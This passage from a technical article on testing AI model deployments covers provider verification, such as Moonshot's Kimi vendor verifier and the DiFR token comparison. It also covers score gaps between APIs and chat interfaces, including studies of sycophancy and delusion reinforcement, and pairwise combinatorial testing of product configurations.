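3. MMMU Pro uses more varied images to find errors in how the provider prepares them for the model.
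4. AIME2025, a set of competition maths problems, needs very long answers. These expose faults in the cache of earlier tokens and damage from quantisation (storing numbers with fewer bits to save memory), which short tests can miss.
5. The tool-call test runs as described above.
6. SWE-bench tests the model as a coding agent. Moonshot has not published this part because it depends on a sandbox.

The parameter check was added because wrong sampling settings caused many of the odd benchmark scores that users reported. Moonshot's API now requires a temperature of 1.0 in thinking mode. According to EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, the check sends 11 tiny requests for each mode, one with no special settings, five with the correct value of a setting and five with a wrong value. A correct provider accepts the first six and rejects the other five. Rejecting wrong values protects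 customers from bad settings, but it also prevents them from requesting temperature zero to compare tokens.

Moonshot took about 15 hours to run the whole sequence on two servers with eight GPUs each. That is reasonable for a provider launching a model, but a lot for a product team checking five endpoints every week. The parameter check requires almost no resources, and a team can run the public half of the tool-call test through an ordinary API.

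### How a chat template broke tool calls

The table shows the vLLM run after repairs. In the first attempt, the same test produced only 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from the official API.

The main cause was the chat template, a small program that comes with a model and turns a list of messages into the single text the model reads. Kimi's template needs an option that adds a marker to open the assistant's turn. For security reasons, vLLM passes only the options that the template declares, and Kimi's template did not declare this one. The prompt therefore stopped after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation in plain text instead of replying or calling a tool, with no error message. The engineer found the fault by building the prompt outside vLLM and sending it directly to the model, which eliminated most of the failures.

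A second fault affected conversations that contained earlier tool calls. vLLM converted an empty message into a list with one empty item, and the template, which expected plain text, pasted the list's code into the prompt. The parser that reads the model's output also had a fault. Tool call labels in Kimi's format look like "functions.search:2", but the model sometimes wrote "search:2", apparently copying labels from earlier in the conversation. The parser couldn't find the dot, so it discarded the whole call.

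Moonshot corrected the template, which raised the number of valid calls to 1,007. Most of the remaining errors were calls to tools not included in the current request. The official API prevents these errors by restricting the model to the tools in the request, and also corrects old labels before the model sees them. vLLM had neither feature at the time.

The weights were the same before and after the repairs. The broken prompt produced plain text, so a short question-and-answer test might have passed in the first attempt, while a coding assistant that depends on tools would have been nearly useless. Recorded tests would not have helped either. A few live tool calls at each endpoint, including some late in a conversation, would probably have caught the main fault within minutes.

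### Differences in the service around the model

Two providers may give equally good answers and still not be interchangeable. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined hosted open models in the last quarter of 2025, using request logs and measurements from AI Ping, a service that routes requests between providers. Most prices for popular models were close to the developer's own price, but speed, context length, supported protocols and error handling varied much more.

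Context length matters most when it falls below what a task needs. If provider C cuts the window in half, the coding assistant may work normally in new sessions and fail in long ones. The API protocol a product uses also limits the choice of provider. In a test of 18 providers, an average of 12.2 supported each model through an interface compatible with OpenAI's, but only 3.6 through one compatible with Anthropic's.

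Some providers also returned an "OK" status code for failed requests, with an empty body or an error message. A test harness that checks only the status code will record an outage as an empty answer and count it as the model's failure. The share of slow responses ranged from under 0.3% at some providers to nearly 5% at others, though Li and colleagues do not publish their definition of slow. Speeds also changed between a model's first week at a provider and the last week of the study, so a single comparison goes out of date.

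The study found that routing cut the cost of one Qwen model by 37.8%, but it did not measure answer quality, so it can't show whether the cheaper answers were as good. Several of its authors also work for the company behind AI Ping, which has a commercial interest in showing that providers differ. This matters less for the findings on error messages and protocols, which any team can check with a few requests.

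### Comparing tokens with a trusted copy

Someone who has a model's weights can test an endpoint much more precisely. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) feeds a provider's answer through a trusted copy of the model, which shows which token the copy would have chosen at each position. This is faster than generating the answer again, because the copy can process all the positions at once.

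Random sampling would normally spoil the comparison, so both sides use the same seed. Many backends pick a token by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total:

*zᵢ* = *ℓᵢ* + *T* · *gᵢ*

Here *ℓᵢ* is the model's score for token *i*, *T* is the temperature and *gᵢ* is the noise, which the seed determines. With the noise fixed, only differences in the scores can change which token is chosen. The method measures how far the provider's token ranks below the copy's top-ranked token, which is zero when they match, and averages this gap over many tokens.

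With a correct setup, more than 98% of tokens matched. But the match rate alone is a poor way to detect minor faults, because it often stayed above 95% when they were present. Averaging the size of the misses over 300 tokens was enough to distinguish a 4-bit quantised model from the original almost perfectly. Smaller faults took more data to detect. For one Qwen model, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was still hard to detect after 10,000 tokens when the trusted results came from several kinds of hardware, because normal variation in those results hid the difference.

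Karvonen and colleagues also tried the method on five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. They used temperature zero, which removes the need for a shared seed, and collected about 500,000 tokens from each provider. Groq's results were close to the full-precision reference. SiliconFlow's resembled an 8-bit version, as advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the gap. The method shows that an endpoint's setup differs from the reference, but it doesn't measure whether the answers are worse.

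For most product teams, needing the model's weights is the bigger obstacle. Anthropic could use this method to compare Claude on Amazon Bedrock with Claude on its own API, but a customer can't. A dishonest provider could also evade the method by running the correct model only for requests at temperature zero. Detecting accidental faults is a more realistic use of the method, which is sensitive to them and costs little to run.

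### Whether the developer's API is an arbitrary standard

Every comparison so far needs a reference. The model developer's own API is the obvious choice, but a provider that fails Moonshot's test could fairly object to it for three reasons. First, Moonshot defines recall as the proportion of calls "that should have been triggered", but nobody established that those calls were right. They are the calls the official API made in one run, and another run would give a somewhat different list. Second, the official API includes label corrections and output restrictions that are not in the weights. Third, Moonshot sells access to this API, and its newsletter *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) presents the test results alongside a recommendation of its own service.

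A developer's API can be faulty too, as Anthropic's was for weeks in 2025. Results that differ from the reference can also be better. In the backend study, the DeepSeek model solved 25.1% of the programming problems on vLLM, compared with 20.6% on the reference library.

The objection is weaker against some checks than others. Whether arguments are valid and maths answers are correct doesn't depend on what the official API did. The F1 threshold allows for the official API's own variation, and a copy that makes 218 valid tool calls where the original makes 1,286 is clearly broken. Customers who choose Kimi for its published scores can also reasonably want the setup that produced them. Moonshot tells other providers to make the label corrections too, so the corrections are better seen as part of running the model properly than as an unfair advantage.

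So the official API is a sensible standard for checking whether a provider reproduces the developer's service, but not for judging whether the provider is good enough for a particular product. The coding assistant's team can learn very little from an F1 of 72% or 74%. If the assistant already works well at provider A, the team can use A as the baseline and run the same tasks several times at B and C, with the same tools and settings. If B fixes as many bugs as A and handles errors properly, a low score on Moonshot's test is no reason to reject it. If B does worse, the parameter and tool-call checks are a quick way to start looking for the cause.

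## Whether API test results hold in the chat interface

After comparing providers, the coding assistant's team still has four interfaces to test. The API is the easiest to test, because a script can send it thousands of requests overnight. A script that tests the web chat has to open a browser, type each message and read the answer off the page. If API results also held for the web chat, the team could skip most of that work.

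A test result has context validity if it predicts behaviour in a setting other than the one the tester used. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, took the idea from psychology, where it is one of three parts of ecological validity, or how well a test predicts real-world behaviour. The other two parts concern the test's content and task. An API test can use real questions from developers and still lack context validity if the web chat processes them differently.

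### What a chat product adds to the model

| Component | Chat product | Plain API request |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The company's own, usually hidden | None, unless the developer adds one |
| Routing | May depend on the account, the subscription, an experiment or the topic | Depends mainly on the model named in the request |
| Memory | Saved facts, custom instructions, earlier chats | Only what the developer sends |
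| Tools | May start automatically, as web search often does | Off, unless the developer turns them on |
| Settings | The company chooses temperature and reasoning effort | The developer can change some of them |
| Filters and display | May block, shorten or reformat an answer | Raw response |

Neumann and Singh call such parts "middle layers" in *Caught in the Cascade* and argue that audits miss them by examining only the bare model or the finished application. Even the text box can affect a test, as when one interface in Wang and colleagues' study turned long pasted prompts into file attachments. The researchers had their software type the text instead.

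Memory makes the same product behave differently for different users. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 people paste 13 prompts into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts, and sent the same prompts to the same models through an API. When the prompt asked for company recommendations, Tesla appeared in 93% of the API's answers but 35% of those users received. The study had no group with memory switched off, so it can't separate the effect of memory from the other differences in the table.

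### Seven chat systems and their APIs

Wang and colleagues measured the combined effect of these layers, except for memory and tools, which they switched off where possible. Between March and May 2026, they tested two ChatGPT systems, two Gemini systems and three Claude models, sending the same questions to each chat interface and to the closest matching API model. Their software operated the chat pages in a real browser and put each question in a new chat. To keep model updates from distorting the comparison, it waited until every session was ready, then submitted the question to all of them within seconds. It ran each question in five separate trials. Gemini's web search could not be switched off, so the researchers instructed the model in the prompt not to use it, in both the chat interface and the API.

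Six of the nine benchmarks cover general knowledge and reasoning, with 858 questions in total. The other three test social bias (BBQ), specialist facts (AA-Omniscience) and sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. The sycophancy test has 100 pairs of posts about personal disputes. In one post the writer is in the right, and in the other the roles are reversed. A model fails a pair if it sides with the writer both times.

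On average, accuracy was 3.4 points higher through the API than through the chat interfaces, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.6. Results were also more consistent through the API. Test-retest agreement, the chance that two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong, was 96.9% through the API and 94.8% through the chat interfaces.

| System | API's lead in accuracy (points) | Agreement, API | Agreement, chat |
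|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 4.6 | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.3 | 97.1% | 96.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 2.4 | 95.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.9 | 96.8% | 95.2% |

All seven systems did worse in the chat interface, but most of the loss of consistency came from the two ChatGPT systems.

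The API's lead over the chat interface varied more between benchmarks than between systems. The API led by 11.9 points on the sycophancy test, 5.3 on WinoGrande (choosing which of two words fits a gap in a sentence), 3.9 on specialist facts, 3.5 on common misconceptions and 2.2 on social bias. On the other four benchmarks, including school maths and science, it led by less than 2 points. Without the sycophancy test, the average lead would be about 2.4 points.

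The API scored higher than the chat interface in 52 of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, lower in seven, and the same in four. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest gap, passing 72.6% of the sycophancy pairs through the API and 44.2% in the chat interface. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% on WinoGrande through the API and 75.0% in the chat interface. That gap was much larger in some of the five runs than in others, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. A manual check found no scoring errors on this benchmark. The drop looks more like an intermittent fault than a steady loss of ability, and a single run could have missed it.

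Wang and colleagues compare these gaps with the difference between GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant, which averaged 4.5 points in absolute value. The newer model scored lower than the older one on eight of the nine benchmarks, so they go too far in concluding that changing the interface can lower scores as much as going back a model version.

The interface can also change which system scores higher. GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant on the bias test through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lost in the chat (90.8% to 93.9%). Across the benchmarks, the rank correlation between API and chat averaged 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. It was only 0.07 for school maths, but all seven API scores were between 97.9% and 99.1%, so chance alone could reorder them. For specialist facts, where API scores ranged from 14% to 63%, the correlation was 0.96. API results are probably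 enough to tell a good model from a poor one, but not to choose between two with similar scores.

### Trying to reproduce the chat through the API

If API settings could reproduce the chat's behaviour, a team could test through the API instead of the browser. Wang and colleagues first added system prompts that people had published for five of the systems, though these copies may be incomplete or out of date. Test-retest agreement in the API fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the chat's 94.8%, so system prompts may explain much of the chat's lower agreement.

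Adding the prompts barely changed the average accuracy gap between the API and the chat, and 22 of 45 comparisons still showed a significant difference. Gemini 3 Flash Fast's 5-point gap on WinoGrande almost disappeared, but its score on the sycophancy test fell from 85.8% to 55.9%, well below the chat's 66.8%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending to a short description, GPT 5.3 Instant scored 88.3% without the prompt and 91.3% in the chat. With the prompt it scored only 63.0%, so adding it made the API result much less realistic.

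The researchers then varied temperature and a related sampling setting for four models and found no significant effect on accuracy. Changing the reasoning effort had a significant effect in one of eight comparisons, where the difference was only 2.2 points. These trials covered two benchmarks and left out the sycophancy test and WinoGrande, where the gaps were largest. The researchers also changed one setting at a time, so a combination of settings might still account for some of the gap.

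### What could explain the gap

The study can't show what caused the gap. Providers do not say exactly which model a chat product uses, so the researchers used documentation and names shown in the interface to match it to an API model. If a match was wrong, they were partly comparing two different models. The chat and the API may also run on different servers, and backend differences alone can change a score by several points.

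Hidden routing is another possibility. The researchers compared three accounts per provider on the bias test and found no significant differences. The three ChatGPT accounts still ranged from 90.7% to 93.9%, a wider spread than the 2.5 points between ChatGPT's API and chat on the same test. The researchers used only one subscription level per provider, so customers on other plans may see different gaps.

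A product team can act on a low score in the chat interface without knowing the cause, since customers get the worse answers either way, but the team needs to know the cause to fix the fault.

### Long conversations about delusions

Single questions can't reveal problems that develop over a long conversation. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through both the API and the chat interface. They used 14 opening messages, many of them from users with signs of mania or a belief in a conspiracy. In one, the user thinks the elevators in a building are responding to their thoughts. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns. For the chat tests, research assistants copied the messages into ChatGPT by hand. Testing each opening on both models and both interfaces produced 56 conversations.

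Two people graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per reply.

| | ChatGPT-4o, API | ChatGPT-4o, chat | ChatGPT-5, API | ChatGPT-5, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Helpful behaviour | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

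An API test would have made ChatGPT-4o look about 70% more harmful than it was in the chat. It would also have suggested that the model almost never refers people to help, with a score of 0.02 compared with 0.81 in the chat. For ChatGPT-5 the gap in harm scores was smaller and reversed, so an API test would have made the model look slightly less harmful than it was in the chat. The reversal is less certain than the smaller gap, because ChatGPT-5's two harm scores differ by 0.31, which is less than the standard error of either one.

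The gap also depended on conversation length. ChatGPT-4o reinforced delusions more strongly through the API than in the chat interface from the start, but the two had converged after about 15 turns. A five-turn test would have shown a larger difference than the full conversations did.

The API conversations went through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and this may explain part of the gap. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) stopped using OpenRouter for *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* because its results differed from those of the providers' own APIs by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale.

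Behaviour through the API also changed over time. According to OpenAI's documentation, the ChatGPT-5 endpoint pointed to the version then used in ChatGPT. In an August 2025 test with the same opening messages, harmful behaviour through this endpoint outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one. By October, the ratio for the same endpoint name had roughly reversed.

### Whether a constant correction could work

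Subtracting 3.4 points from every API score does little to improve it as an estimate of the chat score, even on Wang and colleagues' own data. Across the 63 combinations, the correction reduces the average error only from 3.7 points to 3.4, and it makes 28 of the estimates worse.

A separate correction for each benchmark would also be difficult, because the gap between API and chat scores varies by model. On the sycophancy test, the API score minus the chat score ranges from 28.4 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to −3.0 for GPT 5.3 Instant. Even for one model on one benchmark, studies have found gaps in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues found that GPT 5.3 Instant scored 2.5 points higher in the chat than through the API on the bias test. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) found that it scored 2.8 points lower in the chat, though this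 result was only borderline significant. The two studies sampled different questions, and Wang and colleagues used business accounts while Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues used ChatGPT without logging in.

Encarnación and colleagues also ran every prompt with web search on and off, collecting a total of 4,812 responses. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, the API scored 2.6 points higher than the chat interface without search, but 3.8 points lower with it. A single correction for the difference between interfaces therefore can't cover both settings, and a customer may be able to switch between them with a click.

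Gaps between API and web results can also change over time. Scarso and colleagues repeatedly asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific claim about ethnicity and migration. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast gave it about 75 out of 100 through the API and 72 on the web. Three months later the API still gave 75, but 13 of 15 web runs gave zero. One prompt isn't enough to judge Grok in general, but it shows that a measured gap may no longer hold a few months later.

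A team can't use a constant correction to convert API test results into chat results. It can measure the gap between them for its own product and tasks, but it has to measure again when the model, the harness or either interface changes.

### Which tests need a real interface

Unlike these researchers, the coding assistant's team wrote the harness and can record the full request that each interface sends to the provider. If the web chat and the assistant's API send identical requests to the same endpoint and process the responses with the same code, a live test in the web chat is another sample of the same behaviour. If the requests differ, the team can use the differences to decide what to test. It can compare the requests on each pull request using the recorded tests that already run in every interface.

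| What the test checks | Where to run it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, tool-call format and backend faults at each provider | API | All four interfaces use the same endpoints |
| Bug fixing on complete tasks | Mostly the API, with a smaller shared set in every interface | These runs are expensive, but the harness may differ between interfaces |
| Pasted code, attachments and the display of answers | Every interface, with recorded responses | Each interface has its own code for these |
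| Default settings, memory and resumed sessions | Every interface, live | An API test usually sets these explicitly or leaves them out |
| Web search and cited sources | Every interface with search, live | Search can change both the answer and its sources |
| Refusals and filters | Every interface, live | A filter may exist in only one interface |
| Flattery and harmful advice in long conversations | Web chat, live | Short API tests may give the wrong size of problem, or the wrong direction |

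The rows on sources and refusals are based on large observed differences. In Encarnación and colleagues' study, only about 4% of the web pages cited for a prompt appeared in both the API's answers and the chat's. Scarso and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the pseudo-scientific claim in all 15 web runs but gave it 25 out of 100 every time through the API, so testing only through the API would have missed the refusals.

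The shared set for bug fixing could use the 50 tasks the team already has. Running each task five times in each of the four interfaces, with the same model at provider A, takes 1,000 runs. The team should compare pass rates task by task and check how often repeated runs of the same task give different results, because an intermittent fault like the one on WinoGrande may first appear in those differences. Finding no problems at that endpoint doesn't rule out interaction failures at the others.

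Between these comparisons, the team can use the API for frequent tests and treat a large drop in scores as a warning for every interface. When two candidate versions score within a few points of each other, it should test both in the interfaces customers will use.

An empty test account has no memory, so the team can give its test accounts invented histories, such as a developer who always uses Python or one who has asked for short answers. Wang, Ho and Koyejo tried a simpler version by putting a user profile before each question, and the recommendations became even more varied than the ones real users got. Invented profiles can therefore expose behaviour that tests on an empty account would miss, but the team can't use them to estimate the pass rate for real customers unless the profiles resemble those customers.

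## Covering combinations of settings

Some checks need a real interface, but the coding assistant's team can't run them in all 1,080 configurations. Its test matrix covers 40 configurations by testing each of the 20 pairings of endpoint and interface with a new session and a resumed one, leaving every other setting at its default. If the default is the standard context, the team never tests the extended context with any provider. A different set of just 20 configurations can include every pair of settings at least once.

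### Covering arrays

Engineers call this approach combinatorial testing. Its basic measure is *t*-way coverage, where *t* is the number of factors considered together:

*t*-way coverage = (combinations of *t* values that occur in at least one test) / (all valid combinations of *t* values)

With *t* = 2 the combinations are pairs, such as web chat with extended context, and with *t* = 3 they are triples. A covering array is a list of tests with 100% coverage for the chosen *t*. Testing with an array for *t* = 2 is usually called pairwise testing.

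Kuhn, Kacker, Lei and colleagues (2009), in *Combinatorial Software Testing*, give a small array for an application that has to work with two operating systems, two makes of processor and two internet protocols. There are eight configurations, but four tests cover all the pairs:

| Test | Protocol | Processor | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | IPv4 | Intel | Windows |
| 2 | IPv4 | AMD | Linux |
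| 3 | IPv6 | Intel | Linux |
| 4 | IPv6 | AMD | Windows |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs of values, so the four tests cover all 12 pairs. They don't cover every triple. Windows, an Intel processor and IPv6 never appear together, so the tests would miss a failure that needs all three.

A team can also measure the coverage of tests it already has. Kuhn does this in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* for a system with four on-off switches and the tests 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111. The switches form six pairs, each with four possible combinations of values, which makes 24 value pairs. The tests contain 19 of them, or 79%. The second and third switches always have the same setting in these tests, so two of their four value pairs never occur. Covering all the missing value pairs takes three more tests, for a total of seven, while a team starting from nothing would need only five.

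### How a generator builds an array

Greedy generators are fast, but they don't always find the smallest array. They add one test at a time, always picking the one with the most new pairs, meaning pairs that no earlier test contains. Suppose a greedy generator starts the small array above with Windows, Intel and IPv4. Four candidates for the second test would each add three new pairs, so the generator has to break a tie. Three of them lead to an array of four tests. The fourth (Linux, AMD and IPv6) shares no settings with the first test. If the generator picks it, no remaining test can add more than two new pairs, so the array ends up with five tests.

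Real systems have too many possible tests to score each one, so the generator builds a candidate factor by factor. It starts with a value that appears in many uncovered pairs. It then gives each remaining factor the value that adds the most new pairs with the values already chosen. It builds several candidates this way, with the factors in different random orders, and keeps the best one as the next test. It stops when the tests cover every pair.

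Finding the smallest array is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every large case. IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing* therefore lists greedy algorithms among the usual practical tools. Pairwise testing of on-off switches is an exception, and *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for it. Ten switches have 1,024 configurations, but pairwise testing needs only six tests.

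Covering arrays save more tests as the number of factors grows, because each test covers many combinations at once. A machine with 20 controls and ten settings for each has 10²⁰ configurations, but 180 tests can cover every pair of settings. In general, the number of tests grows roughly with *v*ᵗ log *n*, where *n* is the number of factors and *v* is the number of values for each. Adding a factor therefore requires few extra tests, while adding values or raising *t* requires many.

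### Twenty tests for the coding assistant

The assistant's six factors have 5, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 2 values, so the number of value pairs is the sum of these products:

- Endpoint with interface: 5 × 4 = 20
- Endpoint with each of the other four factors: 5 × (3 + 3 + 3 + 2) = 55
- Interface with each of the other four factors: 4 × (3 + 3 + 3 + 2) = 44
- The other four factors with each other: 9 + 9 + 9 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 45

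That makes 164 pairs. The test matrix covers 74 of them, or 45%, even if its test of resumed sessions waits the full hour.

The same method gives 706 value triples. Of these, 220 include both an endpoint and an interface, 225 include an endpoint but no interface, 180 include an interface but no endpoint, and 81 include neither.

Covering the pairs takes at least 20 tests, because each test has only one endpoint and one interface and there are 20 ways to pair them. Covering the triples takes at least 5 × 4 × 3 = 60. The actual number may be higher, because a set of tests that small may not exist or a generator may fail to find it. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) use a generator on an application with 72 possible platforms. It produces ten tests, while the lower bound is nine.

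For the assistant's pairs, 20 tests are enough:

| Test | Endpoint | Interface | Effort | Tools | Session | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model 1 at A | command line | low | built-in | new | standard |
| 2 | Model 1 at A | editor | medium | web search | long | extended |
| 3 | Model 1 at A | web chat | high | user's own | resumed | standard |
| 4 | Model 1 at A | API | low | web search | resumed | extended |
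| 5 | Model 1 at B | command line | medium | user's own | new | extended |
| 6 | Model 1 at B | editor | low | built-in | resumed | standard |
| 7 | Model 1 at B | web chat | high | built-in | long | extended |
| 8 | Model 1 at B | API | high | web search | new | standard |
| 9 | Model 1 at C | command line | high | user's own | long | standard |
| 10 | Model 1 at C | editor | low | user's own | new | extended |
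| 11 | Model 1 at C | web chat | low | web search | long | standard |
| 12 | Model 1 at C | API | medium | built-in | resumed | extended |
| 13 | Model 2 at A | command line | medium | web search | resumed | extended |
| 14 | Model 2 at A | editor | high | built-in | new | standard |
| 15 | Model 2 at A | web chat | medium | built-in | new | extended |
| 16 | Model 2 at A | API | low | user's own | long | standard |
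| 17 | Model 2 at D | command line | low | web search | resumed | standard |
| 18 | Model 2 at D | editor | medium | user's own | new | extended |
| 19 | Model 2 at D | web chat | high | built-in | long | standard |
| 20 | Model 2 at D | API | medium | user's own | resumed | standard |

These tests also happen to contain 354 of the 706 triples, or about half. Running the team's 50 tasks five times in each test's configuration would take 5,000 runs, compared with 15,000 for a 60-test array that covers the triples and 270,000 for all 1,080 configurations.

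No test in the table combines medium effort, built-in tools, a new session and the standard context, which is probably the combination most customers use. A generator treats rare and popular values the same, so the team should add the most common configurations by hand.

### Forbidden combinations

Some combinations can't run. For example, if provider C doesn't offer the extended context, that removes one pair from the list and 108 configurations from the total, and it makes tests 10 and 12 impossible.

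Skipping those two tests would leave provider C untested in the editor (test 10) and through the API (test 12). The team can instead switch both tests to the standard context and still cover the remaining 163 pairs. Such repairs are harder in larger systems, so it is better to give the generator the forbidden combinations at the start. NIST, the US standards agency where Kuhn and Kacker work, has a free generator called ACTS that accepts them.

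Forbidding some combinations can rule out others. If the API allowed only new sessions, and the extended context were available only in long or resumed ones, no valid configuration would combine the API with the extended context. A team that missed this would keep looking for a test that can't exist. Serra and colleagues derive these implied restrictions before building the array. They also note that forbidden pairs make the problem NP-hard even for on-off switches.

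A forbidden combination, like an unsupported cell in the test matrix, may really be a defect. The team can also test separately that the product rejects the combination with a clear error message.

### How many factors a failure needs

Pairwise testing is useful only if many failures depend on one or two factors. Researchers at NIST began to check this in 1999 by reading reports of software failures and counting the factors needed to reproduce each one. The table combines figures from Kuhn and colleagues' guide. Each cell gives the share of failures that needed at most the number of factors at the top of its column.

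| Type of software | 1 factor | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors | 5 factors | 6 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
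| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% | 100% | 100% |

Most failures need one or two factors, progressively fewer need three or more, and the maximum is small. The guide calls this pattern the interaction rule. According to NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, the original studies found no failure that needed more than six factors, and nobody has found one since. The most complicated medical failure needed four conditions: the device had given a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged.

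The exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough information to count the conditions, and researchers had planted the errors in the aircraft software. *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing* (Kuhn and Reilly, 2002) is the source of the browser and server figures, which are based on 194 bug reports for Mozilla and 171 for Apache. Server reports often listed many configuration settings, of which perhaps only one or two mattered, so some counts may be too high. Others may be too low, because a function that counted as one condition could set several others. The databases also contained only the bugs that people had found, which may have been easier to find than the rest.

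### From the interaction rule to a test plan

The argument for *t*-way testing has four premises:

1. Every failure the team cares about depends on at most *t* factors.
2. The team's list includes those factors and the values that matter.
3. The tests contain every valid combination of *t* values.
4. Whenever a test contains the combination behind a failure, the failure happens and the test oracle recognises it.

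If all four are true, the tests expose every failure the team cares about, so running the remaining configurations would add nothing. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) calls this "pseudoexhaustive" testing and limits the claim to software whose factors have few distinct values and whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. This limit excludes long conversations with an agent, because they are such sequences.

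A generator can guarantee only that the tests contain the combinations. Whether the other premises hold depends on the product, and there are reasons to doubt each of them for AI products.

**The failure data come from conventional software.** Kuhn and colleagues suggest that failures may need few factors because programs rarely check many variables at one point. Of 7,685 branching conditions in aircraft software, 94% involved one or two variables. This explanation should apply to the assistant's harness, which is ordinary code, but it doesn't apply to the model, where the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the whole conversation can all influence the next token. Some known failures of AI systems do need few factors. Qwen's low pass rate in OpenCode, for example, needed only two. But simple failures are the easiest to diagnose and publish, so these examples are weak evidence about other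 failures.

**Failures that survive testing tend to need more factors.** Once a team has fixed everything a pairwise suite can find, any remaining failure among the listed factors needs at least three of them, unless the tests missed it by chance. Use by customers may have a similar effect. Kuhn compares the NIST data with the number of people using each system, from tens of testers for the NASA database to hundreds of millions of users for the network software. The share of failures that needed only one factor falls from 68% to 17% across that range. But the systems also differ in size and purpose, and the 2004 paper found no clear difference between products in use and products in development. The trend is plausible but not firmly established, though it is still a good reason to test some triples in a mature product.

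**The list may omit the factor that matters.** Anthropic's bug with idle sessions depended on how long a user had been away, which a tester could easily have left off the list. If the assistant's team had not listed session state, it could have run all 360 combinations of the other factors in new sessions and found nothing. Its report would still have shown 100% coverage for every *t*. Covering more combinations of the listed factors can't solve this problem, but adding a factor takes little extra testing. For example, a sandbox factor with three values would leave the lower bound for pairs at 20 tests.

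**User language has no finite list of values.** Testers can sort requests into classes, for instance by programming language, length or type of task, and treat those in each class as equivalent. They already do something similar with numbers when they test one long session in place of all possible lengths. Treating requests as equivalent is a much bigger assumption, because two requests of the same type and length can get very different answers. The assistant's 164 pairs therefore cover its settings but not what customers ask it to do.

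### Repeated runs per combination

In an AI product, a test can contain exactly the right combination and still pass by luck. Suppose a failure occurs in 10% of the runs of its combination. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 10% for one run and 41% for five. It first passes 90% at 22 runs:

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.902

In the 20-test array, each pairing of endpoint and interface occurs in only one test, so the team would have to run each test 22 times to give every pair 22 runs, a total of 440 runs for a single task. Using several tasks helps if the failure can occur in any of them. Running each of the 50 tasks once in each configuration would give every pair at least 50 runs, enough to see the failure more than 99% of the time. If the failure occurs only when the user attaches a screenshot, and three of the 50 tasks have one, the chance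 drops to 27%. The type of task then acts as another factor.

A team can see a failure without recognising a problem with the combination of settings. If the assistant fails 20% of its tasks in every configuration, a few extra failures in one of them will look normal, so the team has to compare failure rates, which takes more runs.

Random failures also make the cause harder to find. Each test in the array contains 15 pairs of settings, and any of them could be responsible. With ordinary software, a tester can rule out every pair that also appears in a passing test, but when a failure occurs only 10% of the time, a single pass is little evidence that its pairs are harmless. Rerunning the failing configuration several times and then changing one setting at a time works better.

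### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (October 2026), Qin, Cui and colleagues examined which measure of a test suite best predicts how many faults it finds. They built 295,624 suites of 2 to 50 tests for eight open-source programs, including the Linux kernel and the search tool grep. They compared the number of faults each suite detected with its scores on measures such as *t*-way coverage and how different its tests were from each other.

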